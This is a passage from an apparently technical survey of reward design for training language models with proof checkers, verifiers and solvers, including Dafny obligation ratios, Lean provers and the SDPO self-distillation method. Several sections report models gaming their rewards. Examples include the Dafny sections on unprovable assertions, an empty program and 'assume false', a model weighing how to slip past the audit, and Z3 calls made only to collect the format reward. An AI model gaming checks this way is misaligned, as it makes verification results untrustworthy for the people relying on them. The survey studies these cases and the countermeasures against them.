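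According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Kimina-Prover uses Lean's yes-or-no verdict as its reward, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 adds a reward for keeping a proof's structure consistent after splitting it into subgoals. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes Goedel-Code-Prover, a prover for Lean programs that also splits theorems into subgoals. This prover compares possible splits using a progress score, then trains with GRPO on Lean's verdicts.

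Splitting a proof into subgoals addresses the problem with `left`, where a legal step leaves an unprovable goal. In Seed-Prover, a separate model writes proof sketches, which are outlines made of smaller unproved statements called lemmas. A sketch earns +1 only if Lean accepts its structure, it has at least three lemmas and a language model rates its quality at 0.7 or higher. Another language model first tries to refute each lemma, and one false lemma is enough to reject the sketch. The reward therefore covers whether the remaining goals are true, which Lean's acceptance of a step doesn't establish. However, part of the reward depends on the language models' judgement.

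Outcome rewards work well for these provers partly because their developers choose training problems that suit such rewards. ByteDance's team removed problems that the model could never prove and problems that it proved more than three times in preliminary tests. The training set for *Leanabell-Prover-V2* contains only theorems that the starting model proved in between one-eighth and one-half of its attempts. Groups of attempts then often include both successes and failures, which GRPO or PPO can compare.

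Kim and Yun's evidence comes from much weaker models. STP-Lean solved 59.2% of MiniF2F with 64 attempts after training, while *LongCat-Flash-Prover* lists 84.6% with 32 attempts for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model of similar size. A stronger prover fails less often on the same problems, so there would be fewer groups where every attempt fails and tactic scores are needed to provide a training signal. Tactic scores could still help on problems that developers now discard because the model never proves them, but Kim and Yun didn't test that case separately.

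## Partial credit from program verifiers and constraint solvers

An error report can improve a reward even if nobody identifies the tokens that caused the error. A program verifier checks many separate statements about a program, and the share it proves can serve as a grade for the whole attempt. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues published such a reward for Dafny and for Nagini, a Python verifier.

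### How Dafny checks a loop

The earlier method `CountTo` counts up from i = 0 while i < n, with the invariant i ≤ n and the postcondition i = n. Dafny doesn't run the loop. It considers one arbitrary pass and assumes only that the invariant and the loop condition hold when the pass begins. The result is four proof obligations:

- The invariant holds before the first pass: 0 ≤ n.
- Each pass preserves the invariant: if i ≤ n and i < n, then i + 1 ≤ n.
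- The loop ends: n − i gets smaller with each pass and is never negative when a pass begins.
- The postcondition holds after the loop: if i ≤ n and i ≥ n, then i = n.

The SMT solver then looks for a counterexample to each obligation. A counterexample to the second would be whole numbers with i < n and i + 1 > n. None exist, so the obligation holds. With the mistaken loop condition i ≤ n, the solver can return i = 3 and n = 3, because i then becomes 4, which exceeds n.

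The other three obligations still pass in the faulty version. Even the postcondition passes, because Dafny now assumes after the loop that i is both at most n and greater than n. No number satisfies both, so the solver can't find a counterexample. A program that returns the wrong answer can therefore satisfy most of its obligations.

### The obligation ratio

Ma and colleagues trained models on two tasks. In *code generation*, the model receives a specification and writes both the program and its proof annotations, such as loop invariants. In *annotation repair*, it receives a correct program without its annotations and has to restore the proof. Each attempt is an *episode* of up to 20 turns, in which the model can submit a program, read the verifier's report and submit again.

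The reward uses the five kinds of obligation described earlier. Before training, the environment counts how many obligations of each kind a task has. If a task has N obligations of one kind and the verifier reports e failures of that kind, the score for that kind is

r = max(0, N − e) / N

The *obligation ratio* is the weighted average of these scores, leaving out any kind that the task doesn't have:

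Ω = (sum of w × r) / (sum of w)

In code generation, postconditions have a weight w of 1.0, preconditions and safety conditions 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. Suppose a task has three postconditions and one safety condition, and the verifier proves two of the postconditions and the safety condition. The ratio is (1.0 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.78. A program that doesn't compile gets 0.

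In annotation repair, invariants have a weight of 1.0 and postconditions 0.5, because the task is mainly to find the invariants. The weights matter because some obligations are much easier to prove than others. When all kinds of obligation had equal weight in code generation, a program with trivial invariants and no proved postcondition scored about as well as one that proved the postcondition for a simple case.

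The counts are fixed in advance so that the model can't improve its grade by adding easy obligations. If its own annotations counted, a model that had proved two of three obligations could add ten invariants that are just `true` and raise its share from 2/3 to 12/13.

A weakness of this rule is that it also ignores failures in the model's own annotations. In code generation, the faulty `CountTo` would get a ratio of 1, since its only failed obligation concerns an invariant that the model wrote. Something similar happened in an annotation repair episode that Ma and colleagues reproduce. The model added an assertion that Dafny couldn't prove. Dafny reports such a failure but then assumes the assertion is true for the rest of the method, so the postcondition passed and the ratio rose from 0.67 to 1. A model could in principle exploit this by adding false assertions. There is little sign of this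 on a large scale, since the share of fully verified programs rose along with the reward.

### Hidden probes

A specification describes what a program must achieve, but not the intermediate facts its proof needs. For annotation repair, Ma and colleagues therefore turn each annotation in a reference proof into a *hidden probe*, which the model never sees. The training program inserts each probe into the model's submission as an assertion and checks whether the model's own annotations are enough to prove it.

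In `CountTo`, the reference invariant i ≤ n could be a probe. If the model writes only the invariant i ≥ 0, the probe fails, because i ≥ 0 allows i to be 5 when n is 3.

The probe has to be an assertion instead of an extra invariant, because Dafny assumes every invariant at the start of each loop iteration. If i ≤ n were added as an invariant, Dafny could combine it with the loop condition i < n to prove i + 1 ≤ n, whatever the model had written. When the researchers inserted probes as invariants, submissions with meaningless annotations passed more than half of them. With assertions, the pass rate was about a third as high.

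The training program also drops any probe that Dafny can prove without annotations. On DafnyBench, a collection of 782 human-written Dafny programs, this removes about two-thirds of the probes and leaves most repair tasks with none. The probes therefore add detail mainly on the harder tasks.

### Penalties for cheating

A model can also get a program verified by changing the specification or by telling the verifier to assume what it should prove. A later section covers this problem, called specification hacking. Ma and colleagues check every submission for both. The first check compares the submission's specification with the original, ignoring formatting and comments, and catches a weaker postcondition or an extra precondition. The second looks for commands such as `assume`, which make the verifier accept a statement without proof.

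The score is the obligation ratio, minus 1 if the submission fails this audit, minus another 3 if it contains an unproved assumption, plus 2 if the program verifies honestly. The resulting order is:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Program verifies with the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Program verifies with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
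| Proof relies on a forbidden assumption | −2 or less |

In one episode, the model submitted an essentially empty program, and Dafny reported success because there was nothing left to prove. The submission scored −0.6, which is its ratio of 0.4 minus a penalty of 1.

Another task was impossible. It required a whole number z whose square lies strictly between x and y whenever y exceeds x by more than 2, but no square lies strictly between 4 and 8. The model recognised this and wrote `assume false`. Any counterexample would then have to make a false statement true, so the solver found none and Dafny reported success. The submission scored −3. In its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check.

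The comparison of specifications is reliable because the original is known. The search for forbidden commands uses a list for each language and can miss commands that aren't on it. Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on model size. For the largest model, this share fell to nearly zero.

### One advantage for the whole episode

An episode's reward is the score of its best submission, with small deductions for wasted turns. GRPO then gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote in the episode. The reward uses only the number and kind of failures, not their locations.

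Suppose four episodes on the same task score 0.78, 0.33, 0.33 and 0, and none of them verifies. A pass-or-fail reward would give them all an advantage of 0. With partial credit, the advantages are +1.51, −0.11, −0.11 and −1.30. Partial credit also distinguishes between failed episodes when another episode succeeds. If the scores are 3, 0.78, 0.33 and 0, the episode scoring 0.78 gets an advantage of −0.21 and the one scoring 0 gets −0.88, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would give both −0.58.

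Credit assignment within an episode remains coarse. In one example, the model had to prove that a method detects whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. Its four submissions scored 0.33, 0.67, 1 and 3. The first contained a false invariant, but its tokens received the same advantage as those of the finished proof because only the best score counted. The partial scores would have affected training only if the episode had ended before the fourth submission.

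Ma and colleagues avoided separate rewards for each turn because these gave unproductive extra turns a small net reward, and the model learned to pad its episodes. When they tried a learned value function, the training reward went up, but the share of held-out programs that verified went down. They attribute this to the value function learning to predict the large penalties, which are visible on the surface of a program, better than the obligation ratio.

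### Partial credit compared with pass or fail

To measure the benefit, Ma and colleagues trained the same model with a reward of 1 for an honestly verified program and 0 for anything else. The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 35 billion parameters. These are the shares of held-out DafnyBench tasks it solved:

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
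| Supervised fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit, penalties and bonus | 76.7% | 93.5% |

In code generation, the model trained with the richer reward solved 28 more of the 124 tasks than the model trained with the pass-or-fail reward. In annotation repair, it solved only two more out of 129, which could easily be chance.

The researchers evaluated each model every five training steps and reported its best result on the held-out tasks. The best of many evaluations is partly luck, so all the trained models' figures are probably somewhat too high. This could explain a gap of two tasks, but probably not a gap of 28.

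The code generation runs also used a frozen helper model trained to repair annotations. It rewrote the annotations in each submission, and the better of the two scores counted for the episode. The two runs had different helpers, because the one in the pass-or-fail run had been trained with a pass-or-fail reward. But this difference doesn't explain the gap either, because training with the richer reward reached 88.7% without any helper.

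Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every episode fails, where a pass-or-fail reward provides no signal. This is probably part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why the two tasks differ so much, since the untrained model solved about two-thirds of each. The tasks may differ because partial credit was less informative in annotation repair. Most of those tasks had no hidden probes, so the ratio depended on the few obligations that fail without annotations. If there is just one such obligation, the ratio can only be 0 or 1.

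The penalties may also have contributed to the gain. The pass-or-fail reward gives the same score to an honest failure and an altered specification, while the richer reward scores them differently. A run with pass-or-fail scoring plus the penalties would have shown how much of the gain came from partial credit.

Results on the benchmark of verified Python programs support partial credit, although there was no pass-or-fail run for comparison. The untrained 35-billion-parameter model solved 3.1% of the held-out annotation repair tasks, so nearly all of its early reward had to come from incomplete proofs. Training raised its solve rate to 68.8%. With the same reward, models of up to 14 billion parameters never exceeded 3.4%. Partial credit can help a model learn to finish proofs it can almost complete, but it didn't make up for the smaller models' lack of ability.

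### Asking a solver whether two formulas agree

When a model's output is a logical formula, a solver can compare it with a correct one. In *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models*, Koh, Noller and colleagues (2025) trained a model called WARP to describe the inputs on which a Java program does the most computation. WARP is given the correct formulas for several small input sizes and has to write the formula for a larger one.

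For a version of the sorting algorithm quicksort and three numbers a, b and c, the correct formula is a ≤ c, b ≤ c and a ≤ b. In other words, the numbers are already in order. A model could also write a ≤ b and b ≤ c, which means the same but would fail a comparison of the texts. The training program therefore asks the SMT solver Z3 two questions:

1. Can the correct formula be true while the model's is false?
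2. Can the model's formula be true while the correct one is false?

If the answer to both is no, the formulas are equivalent and the model gets 0.9. It gets another 0.1 for using the right format.

If the model writes only a ≤ c and b ≤ c, Z3 can return a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3 for the second question. This counterexample shows that the formula is too weak, because it allows an input that it should exclude. The reward doesn't use this information, so a formula with one missing condition earns no more than nonsense in the same format.

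WARP has three billion parameters and solved 41.1% of 671 test problems. The standard instruction-tuned model of the same size solved 9.8%, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 88.4%. The experiment shows that training with equivalence checks can work. Koh and colleagues didn't train a model with any other reward, so it doesn't show whether equivalence checks work better than a simpler check.

Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, provide such a comparison. Their model reads a logic puzzle in ordinary language, writes a program that passes the puzzle to a solver, and answers whether the puzzle has a solution. A right answer alone is weak evidence, because a model can guess it or reach it through a faulty formula. The reward therefore has four parts:

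| Part | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answer is in the right format | 0.1 |
| Answer is right, "I don't know" or wrong | 1, 0 or slightly below −1 |
| Last solver call runs and uses the assigned solver | 0.1 |
| Formula is equivalent to the one behind the puzzle | 1 |

A random guess is right half the time, so it earns slightly less than 0 on average for correctness. Answering "I don't know" is therefore better for a model that can only guess.

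With this reward, Qwen3.5-9B answered 97.2% of the test puzzles correctly. Without the equivalence part, accuracy fell to 91.2%, and the share of formulas that matched the puzzle fell from 94.0% to 80.6%. Some solver calls only loaded Z3 and printed a message, which was enough to receive the 0.1 for a working call. These figures are averages over three training runs, and the 6-point gap in accuracy is well above the variation between runs.

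When a puzzle has no solution, the equivalence check confirms the answer but not that the model translated the puzzle correctly. Any two formulas that can never be true are equivalent, so any contradiction, even "x and not x", would earn the full point.

The check is also all or nothing, although Z3 could support partial credit. The correct formula is a list of clauses, and the training program could use Z3 to check which of them follow from the model's formula. It would also have to check that the correct formula implies the model's formula, because a contradictory formula implies every clause, just as `assume false` satisfies every obligation in Dafny.

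### AIProver's ladder of rewards

In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) give partial credit for equivalence. Their system translates theorems and proofs from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. Lean can check that the translated proof is valid, but not that it proves the intended theorem. The training program therefore also tries to prove in Lean that the translated theorem implies a reference version, and that the reference version implies the translation. The equivalence score is 1 if both proofs succeed, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does.

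| Result | No match | Half match | Full match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file, but the proof has gaps | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| Lean accepts a complete proof | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 to 1 |

A file that Lean rejects gets 0.05, and a missing file gets 0. The last 0.10 depends on how close the proof's length is to the reference proof's.

The correct theorem with an unfinished proof gets 0.50, more than a complete proof of an unrelated theorem. But a complete proof of a half-matching theorem gets 0.60. Suppose the original theorem covers all whole numbers and the model proves it only for even ones. The reference implies this weaker version, so it can count as a half match. A model that can't finish the full proof would then score higher by adding an assumption and proving the weaker theorem. The check can also fail to recognize an equivalent theorem, since failing to find a proof of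 equivalence doesn't mean the theorems differ.

Jana also co-wrote RLSF, and this paper calls its training method "Agentic RLSF". However, the method gives each episode a single score instead of a reward for each token. The full certificate, including the positions of Lean's errors, goes to a separate coding agent, which rewrites the *harness*, the software that runs the model and its tools. The model can read Lean's messages during an episode, but they affect the training update only through the final score.

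Jana and colleagues also don't divide the advantages by the standard deviation, because scores within most groups are similar and the division would amplify noise. If half the attempts in a group get 0.05 and half get 0.15, their advantages are −0.05 and +0.05. With the division, as in the Dafny experiments, they would be −1 and +1. Partial credit therefore has much less influence on AIProver in groups where every attempt does badly.

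On 771 research-level theorems, AIProver's success rate within four attempts rose from 15.7% to 36.7%. Rewriting the harness, without training the model, raised it to 22.6%. The rest of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and further changes to the harness. The researchers didn't train a version with a pass-or-fail reward, so the ladder's contribution is unknown. The test theorems had no reference versions in Lean, so two language models judged whether the translations were correct.

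### Training a model to write counterexamples

A counterexample can also help a model repair a proof. Sun, Yang and Pei (2026), in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, trained TopoVerus, a 32-billion-parameter model, to repair failed proofs in Verus. Verus often reports only which obligation failed, so the model writes its own counterexample before attempting the repair.

One of their examples is a binary search, which looks for a target in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. A faulty invariant says that every value from position `high` onwards is greater than the target. The list 1, 3, 5 with target 5 and `high` = 2 is a counterexample, because the value at position 2, counting from 0, equals the target. This suggests changing the invariant to cover only the positions after `high`.

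The reward includes 1 point if Verus accepts the repaired program and a smaller amount for using the counterexample format. Any change to the code or the specification reduces the total to 0. Verus never checks the counterexample, so an impossible one does not lower the reward if the repair works.

Part of the reward also depends on the order of the invariants. In a binary search, the invariants that keep positions inside the list must come before those about the values at these positions. Before training, the researchers worked out these dependencies by testing which sets of reference invariants hold when combined. This part of the reward is the share of reference invariants that appear in the repair, multiplied by the share of dependencies in the right order. A repair with four of five invariants and three of four dependencies in order would score 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

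This test is looser than the hidden probes for Dafny because it compares the wording of invariants. Two invariants match if they share at least 60% of their symbols and words. The faulty binary search invariant differs from the correct one by a single symbol, so the two would probably match.

Sun and colleagues tested four versions on 471 problems, with one chain of up to ten repair attempts per problem:

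| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised, with ordinary reasoning | 39.3% |
| Supervised, with counterexamples | 50.5% |
| Pass-or-fail reward added | 53.7% |
| Reward for invariants and their order added | 61.6% |

The largest gain came from writing counterexamples, before any reinforcement learning. The reward for invariants and their order added 7.9 points, more than twice the gain from the pass-or-fail reward. However, that reward was based on a reference proof, not on the solver's feedback on the model's attempt.

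The researchers also gave the counterexamples to other models to see whether they were useful outside TopoVerus. On 118 difficult failed proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 37 with ordinary explanations and 46 with counterexamples from the fully trained model. The same change increased the number of repairs from 14 to 23 for DeepSeek-V4 and from 16 to 18 for Qwen3-Coder. For DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3-Coder, counterexamples from the version trained with only the pass-or-fail reward helped just as much.

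## Letting the model read the error message

A fixed rule for placing blame is only as accurate as the error location the checker reports. In January 2026, Hübotter and colleagues replaced the rule with the language model. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), puts the error message in the model's prompt and measures how this changes the probability of each token the model has already written. Tokens that become less likely get a negative advantage.

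### Scoring the same attempt twice

A round of SDPO starts like a round of GRPO. The model samples several outputs for a prompt, and a checker tests them. The model then processes each output a second time with a longer prompt, which contains the checker's message and an instruction to solve the problem correctly. It writes nothing new in this pass and only computes how likely each token would have been. Hübotter and colleagues call the model in this role the *self-teacher*. The advantage of a token is

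Aₜ = log [ P(token | prompt, message, text so far) / P(token | prompt, text so far) ]

where log is the natural logarithm.

The last line of program B is `cout << totl;`. If each name is one token, the model might give `totl` a probability of 0.6 without the compiler's message and 0.1 with the message about an undeclared name in its context. The advantage of `totl` is then log(0.1 / 0.6), or about −1.8. If the semicolon has a probability of 0.98 in both cases, its advantage is 0. GRPO gave both tokens an advantage of −0.58.

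SDPO also computes advantages for tokens that the model didn't write. If the probability of `total` rises from 0.3 to 0.8, its advantage is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about +1.0, so the same update makes the correct name more likely. Hübotter and colleagues do this for the 100 most likely tokens at each position. This could help with omissions, which a reward vector can't attribute to any token. A message about a missing brace can raise the probability of a brace where the model should have written one.

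Training can also penalize tokens before the reported error, because the self-teacher has the error message in its prompt from the first token. In the Lean proof of "p or q", the model wrote `left` one line before the reported error. A self-teacher that has the message may give `right` a higher probability at that point, though this isn't guaranteed.

Training one model to match another's predictions is called distillation, and this method is self-distillation because both sets of predictions come from the same model. (*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) uses the term differently, for training a Lean prover on complete proofs of altered theorems.) The second pass adds little time because the model generates no new text. The self-teacher's parameters must change more slowly than the model's or stay fixed. When Hübotter and colleagues used the current model as the self-teacher, training eventually diverged.

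### Results on programming problems

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench v6, a collection of programming contest questions. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 27.9%. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%, and SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the generations. Both methods trained on the same problems used for evaluation, with half of the tests available during training and all of them in the evaluation. The comparison is still fair, but the scores don't show how well either model would do on new problems.

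SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size. It was small for the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on an older model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Hübotter and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models' limited ability to use information in a prompt. Averaging the two methods' advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, helped the 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

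They also tested the effect of the feedback's information separately from the effect of its placement, which RLSF's C++ experiment didn't do. In one version, they averaged SDPO's advantages over each output and gave every token that average. This version still beat GRPO, so the feedback helped even without localisation. Separate advantages for each position did better, so placement helped too, and separate advantages for the 100 most likely tokens at each position did best.

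Error messages supply only part of that information. If any attempt in the group succeeds, SDPO's standard prompt shows the self-teacher that solution instead of the message. The message appears only when every attempt has failed, which is exactly when GRPO learns nothing. A comparison after 60 training steps shows what each source adds:

| Feedback in the self-teacher's prompt | Accuracy after training |
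|---|---|
| Error message or failed test only | 39.9% |
| The model's own successful solution only | 42.6% |
| Both sources | 48.3% |
| Both sources and the original attempt | 44.5% |

Error messages alone did no better than GRPO's final 41.2%, although the GRPO run was longer. When the model's own solutions were also available, the error messages added almost six points.

### A reliable message and an unreliable reader

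With RLSF, a researcher can trace every penalised token to an entry in the compiler's report. This isn't possible with SDPO, because even when the compiler correctly reports that `totl` is undeclared, the position and size of the penalty depend on how that message changes the model's predictions. SDPO can therefore give a correct token a negative advantage or fail to penalise a faulty one. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's advantages are biased estimates of what increases the reward, and that uninformative or misleading feedback may prevent learning.

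Even when feedback is correct, its wording can change which parts of an attempt get blamed. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using either a reference solution or a critique by a larger model as feedback. The critique copied the correct steps of the attempt word for word and rewrote the wrong ones. Average accuracy was 30.6% with the reference solution and 35.8% with the critique, compared with 19.7% for GRPO. The exact figures mean little, because the test had only 30 problems and they report each method's best result during training.

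In their plots of individual tokens, nearly every token of a fully correct answer could get a negative advantage when the prompt contained a reference solution, because the reference used different notation and phrasing. With the critique, the negative values clustered around the mistake. The critique had to copy the correct steps, because when it said only that a step was correct, the tokens in that step again got negative advantages. SDPO's formula measures how well a token fits the text in the prompt, which can differ from whether the token is right.

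Self-distillation can also change how a model reasons. On undergraduate chemistry questions, SDPO gave Olmo3-7B-Instruct much shorter answers and an accuracy of 80.0%, while GRPO reached at most 57.5%. But on mathematics, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that SDPO lowered one model's score on AIME 2024 by about 40% when the self-teacher had full solutions, while GRPO raised it slightly.

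Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to the model using fewer words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often come before it reconsiders a step. On 100 problems, the model used about 180 such words per answer when it worked alone and about 9 when it had a solution to follow. Training towards the second style teaches the model a confidence that depends on already having the answer. An error message reveals much less than a solution, so this objection is weaker for training on error messages alone.

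### Do models make good use of error messages?

SDPO relies on the model predicting better once it has seen the error message. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, tested something close to this on difficult Lean problems from MiniF2F. They took one failed proof for each problem, varied what the prompt said about it, and sampled four new proofs for each version of the prompt. They counted a problem as solved if Lean accepted at least one of the four. They used two models and trained neither during the experiment.

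| Prompt, in addition to the theorem | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and notice of an earlier failure | 33 | 35 |
| The same, with the error message | 41 | 30 |
| The same, with the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The same, with the failed proof and another problem's message | 26 | 16 |

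For Qwen, adding the correct message to the failed proof raised the number of solved problems from 18 to 40. A message from another problem raised it only to 26, or to 27 when Li and Li chose one of similar type and length. Qwen was therefore using the message's information about that particular proof. DeepSeek-Prover solved 14 problems without the message and 12 with it, so it showed no such benefit.

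Much of Qwen's improvement came on 50 problems where its failed proof used the syntax of Lean 3, an older version that the checker rejects. The error message raised the number solved from 8 to 25 on those problems, but only from 10 to 15 on the other 117. DeepSeek-Prover may have had a related difficulty. The names that Lean reported as unknown in the model's failed proofs had been valid in an older version of Lean's mathematics library, but the maintainers had since renamed them. Being told that a name is unknown doesn't help a model much if it has never learned the new one.

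The failed proof itself did a lot of harm. When the prompt included it without the error message, DeepSeek-Prover copied it exactly in 61% of its new attempts and Qwen in 17%. A failed proof of a different theorem caused almost no such copying and no clear loss of accuracy. This fits Hübotter and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5% when the self-teacher's prompt included the original attempt. SDPO's standard prompt leaves the attempt out, although the self-teacher still receives the part of the attempt that comes before each token it scores.

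For both models, the instruction to write a correct proof worked at least as well as any prompt that included the failed proof and its error message. This result is less decisive for training than for proof repair, because Li and Li asked frozen models to write a complete new proof, whereas SDPO needs only useful changes in the probabilities of existing tokens. A self-teacher can provide these changes even if it can't solve the problem.

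Hübotter and colleagues have direct evidence of this. They ran SDPO on single problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, updating the model after every 16 attempts. For most of these problems, the initial self-teacher never wrote a correct program. Yet on the nine hardest, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs. Repeated sampling from the untrained model succeeded in 41.5% of runs, and keeping the earlier messages in the prompt without training in 35.6%. The nine include only problems that at least one of the three methods solved, so the percentages would be lower on an unselected set.

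### Correcting the self-teacher

Several methods from 2026 try to make SDPO's advantages more trustworthy. Shen and colleagues first worked out what the advantages measure. If the model's predictions with and without feedback are consistent with each other in the sense of probability theory, the advantages of an output's tokens add up to

log [ P(feedback | prompt, output) / P(feedback | prompt) ]

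The total measures how much the output helps to predict the feedback. If the feedback had a probability of 0.1 before the output and 0.4 after it, the total would be log 4, or about 1.4.

Code can make the feedback more likely without solving the problem. Taken literally, the formula would even reward `totl`, since a misspelled name makes a message about that name more likely. SDPO's prompt works against this by presenting the message as a comment on an earlier attempt and asking for a correct solution. Shen and colleagues had a different concern, that some text fits the feedback whatever the question was. In one of their examples, the word `import` and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" received as much reward as the choice of algorithm.

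Their correction, CREDIT, scores the same output and feedback again with an unrelated problem in the prompt. It then subtracts a tenth of the resulting log-probability from each token's advantage. Text that would be likely for any problem loses the most. The correction adds about 1% to training time. Subtracting half instead of a tenth made the results worse.

In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) object that SDPO never trains the self-teacher to interpret feedback. Their method, VPD, adds a second kind of update, made once for every five ordinary ones. It trains the self-teacher, with the feedback in the prompt, to give outputs that passed the check higher probabilities than the model gives them without feedback, and to give outputs that failed lower ones. The checker's verdict thus regains some influence over the advantages,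 but only through whole outputs, and the model still determines which tokens to blame. VPD takes 30% to 55% longer to run than SDPO.

A third objection concerns the direction of the update. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that a step towards a better self-teacher can make the model worse. Here is an example with three possible answers:

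| Answer | Reward | Model | Self-teacher | Model after one small step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 70% | 14% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 60% | 2% | 50% |
| Bad | 0 | 30% | 28% | 35% |

The self-teacher's average reward is 0.71 and the model's is 0.40. A training step multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of a tenth of its advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. SDPO's formula gives the mediocre answer an advantage of log(0.02 / 0.6), or −3.4, so the step mainly removes probability from that answer. Much of that probability goes to the bad answer, whose advantage is close to 0, and the average reward falls slightly, to 0.396. If the self-teacher stayed the same, further steps would eventually bring the model to 0.71. In practice the feedback and the self-teacher keep changing, so the model may never recover the lost reward.

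The alternative, DistIL, adapts DAgger, an older method in which a learner acts and an expert shows what it should have done in each situation. DistIL raises each token's probability in proportion to the self-teacher's probability for it. In the example, moving a tenth of the way towards the self-teacher would raise the average reward to 0.43.

DistIL also accounts for how each token affects the rest of the text, which SDPO ignores. SDPO compares the two predictions at each token separately, much like adding a checker's reward directly to one token's advantage. DistIL passes later disagreements back to earlier tokens, as PPO does with returns. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step problem where the token-by-token method stays at an average reward of 1/3 while the full calculation reaches 2/5.

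All of these teams trained Qwen3-8B on the LiveCodeBench problems:

| Experiment | GRPO | SDPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | 41.2% | 48.8% | |
| Shen and colleagues, CREDIT | not given | 48.1% | 49.8% |
| Li and colleagues, VPD | 45.6% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| Agrawal and colleagues, DistIL | 40.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% |

SDPO beat GRPO each time, by 1.7 to 7.6 points. The size of its advantage therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers tuned GRPO and on other details. The new methods improved on SDPO by about two points, which is two or three of the 131 problems. None of the experiments compares the three corrections with each other.

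The VPD paper also reports two settings where the approach fails. SDPO's accuracy collapsed when training started from a model without instruction tuning, and also when training used hard mathematics problems. VPD delayed the collapse in both cases, but GRPO remained more accurate.

### Training on the revised attempt

A model can also learn from feedback by writing a second attempt. In Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, the model answers, receives a critique and answers again. Training then makes the second answer more or less likely as a response to the original prompt, without the critique. (The method's name, RLTF, is the same as that of the unit-test method from 2023, but the two are unrelated.)

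The advantage is the reward of the second answer minus the average reward of the first answers. If a quarter of the first answers were right, a correct revision gets +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. The critique helps the model find better answers, but the reward determines whether training reinforces them. A misleading critique therefore does less damage than in SDPO if the check is reliable. However, credit is coarser because every token of the revision gets the same advantage.

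Song and colleagues also trained the model to predict the critique, in addition to ordinary reinforcement learning. Both methods did well on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. An eight-billion-parameter model solved 37% of the puzzles after GRPO, 80% after training on revisions and 88% after training to predict critiques. The gains on MATH-500 were much smaller, from 52.6% with GRPO to 54.8% with revisions and 56.7% with critique prediction.

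The critiques came from a 235-billion-parameter model, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's knowledge. When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, training on revisions worked less well. A compiler message would fall between the two, since it identifies a fault but rarely explains how to solve the problem.

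## What soundness guarantees and where it stops

Every method so far starts from a checker's verdict, and then either a fixed rule or a language model decides which tokens to blame. Jha and colleagues call RLSF's token-level rewards "sound" and contrast them with the learned reward models of RLHF, which they think may be unsound. In logic, a verifier is sound if everything it accepts satisfies the specification. This guarantee is strong because it covers every input. When Dafny accepts `CountTo`, the method returns n for every n, including values nobody would have thought to test.

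But soundness is a property of a yes-or-no verdict, and a reward is a number that training tries to increase. A high reward reliably means a good output only if all of these conditions hold:

- The logic is sound, so its rules never lead from true statements to a false one.
- The implementation is correct, so no bug lets a bad proof through.
- The specification says what its author wanted.
- The output answers that specification and not an easier one.
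- The reward rule gives good outputs more than bad ones.

Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The logic and the verifier have worked correctly, but the reward is wrong because the specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

The reward rule can fail even when the other conditions hold. Under RLSF's C++ rule, a broken 20-line program can receive a higher reward than a correct 9-line one, even though the compiler's output is correct for both. Soundness also doesn't determine which token is at fault when several repairs would fix the reported error.

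In RLSF's experiments, the specification is the weak point. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a C++ program does what its pseudo-code describes, so Jha and colleagues count a program as correct if it passes its tests. Tests aren't sound, because a program can pass all of them and fail on another input. For the chemistry tasks, the reaction data leaves out by-products, so the researchers couldn't require the atoms on both sides to balance. They used a weaker atom check, which many wrong products pass.

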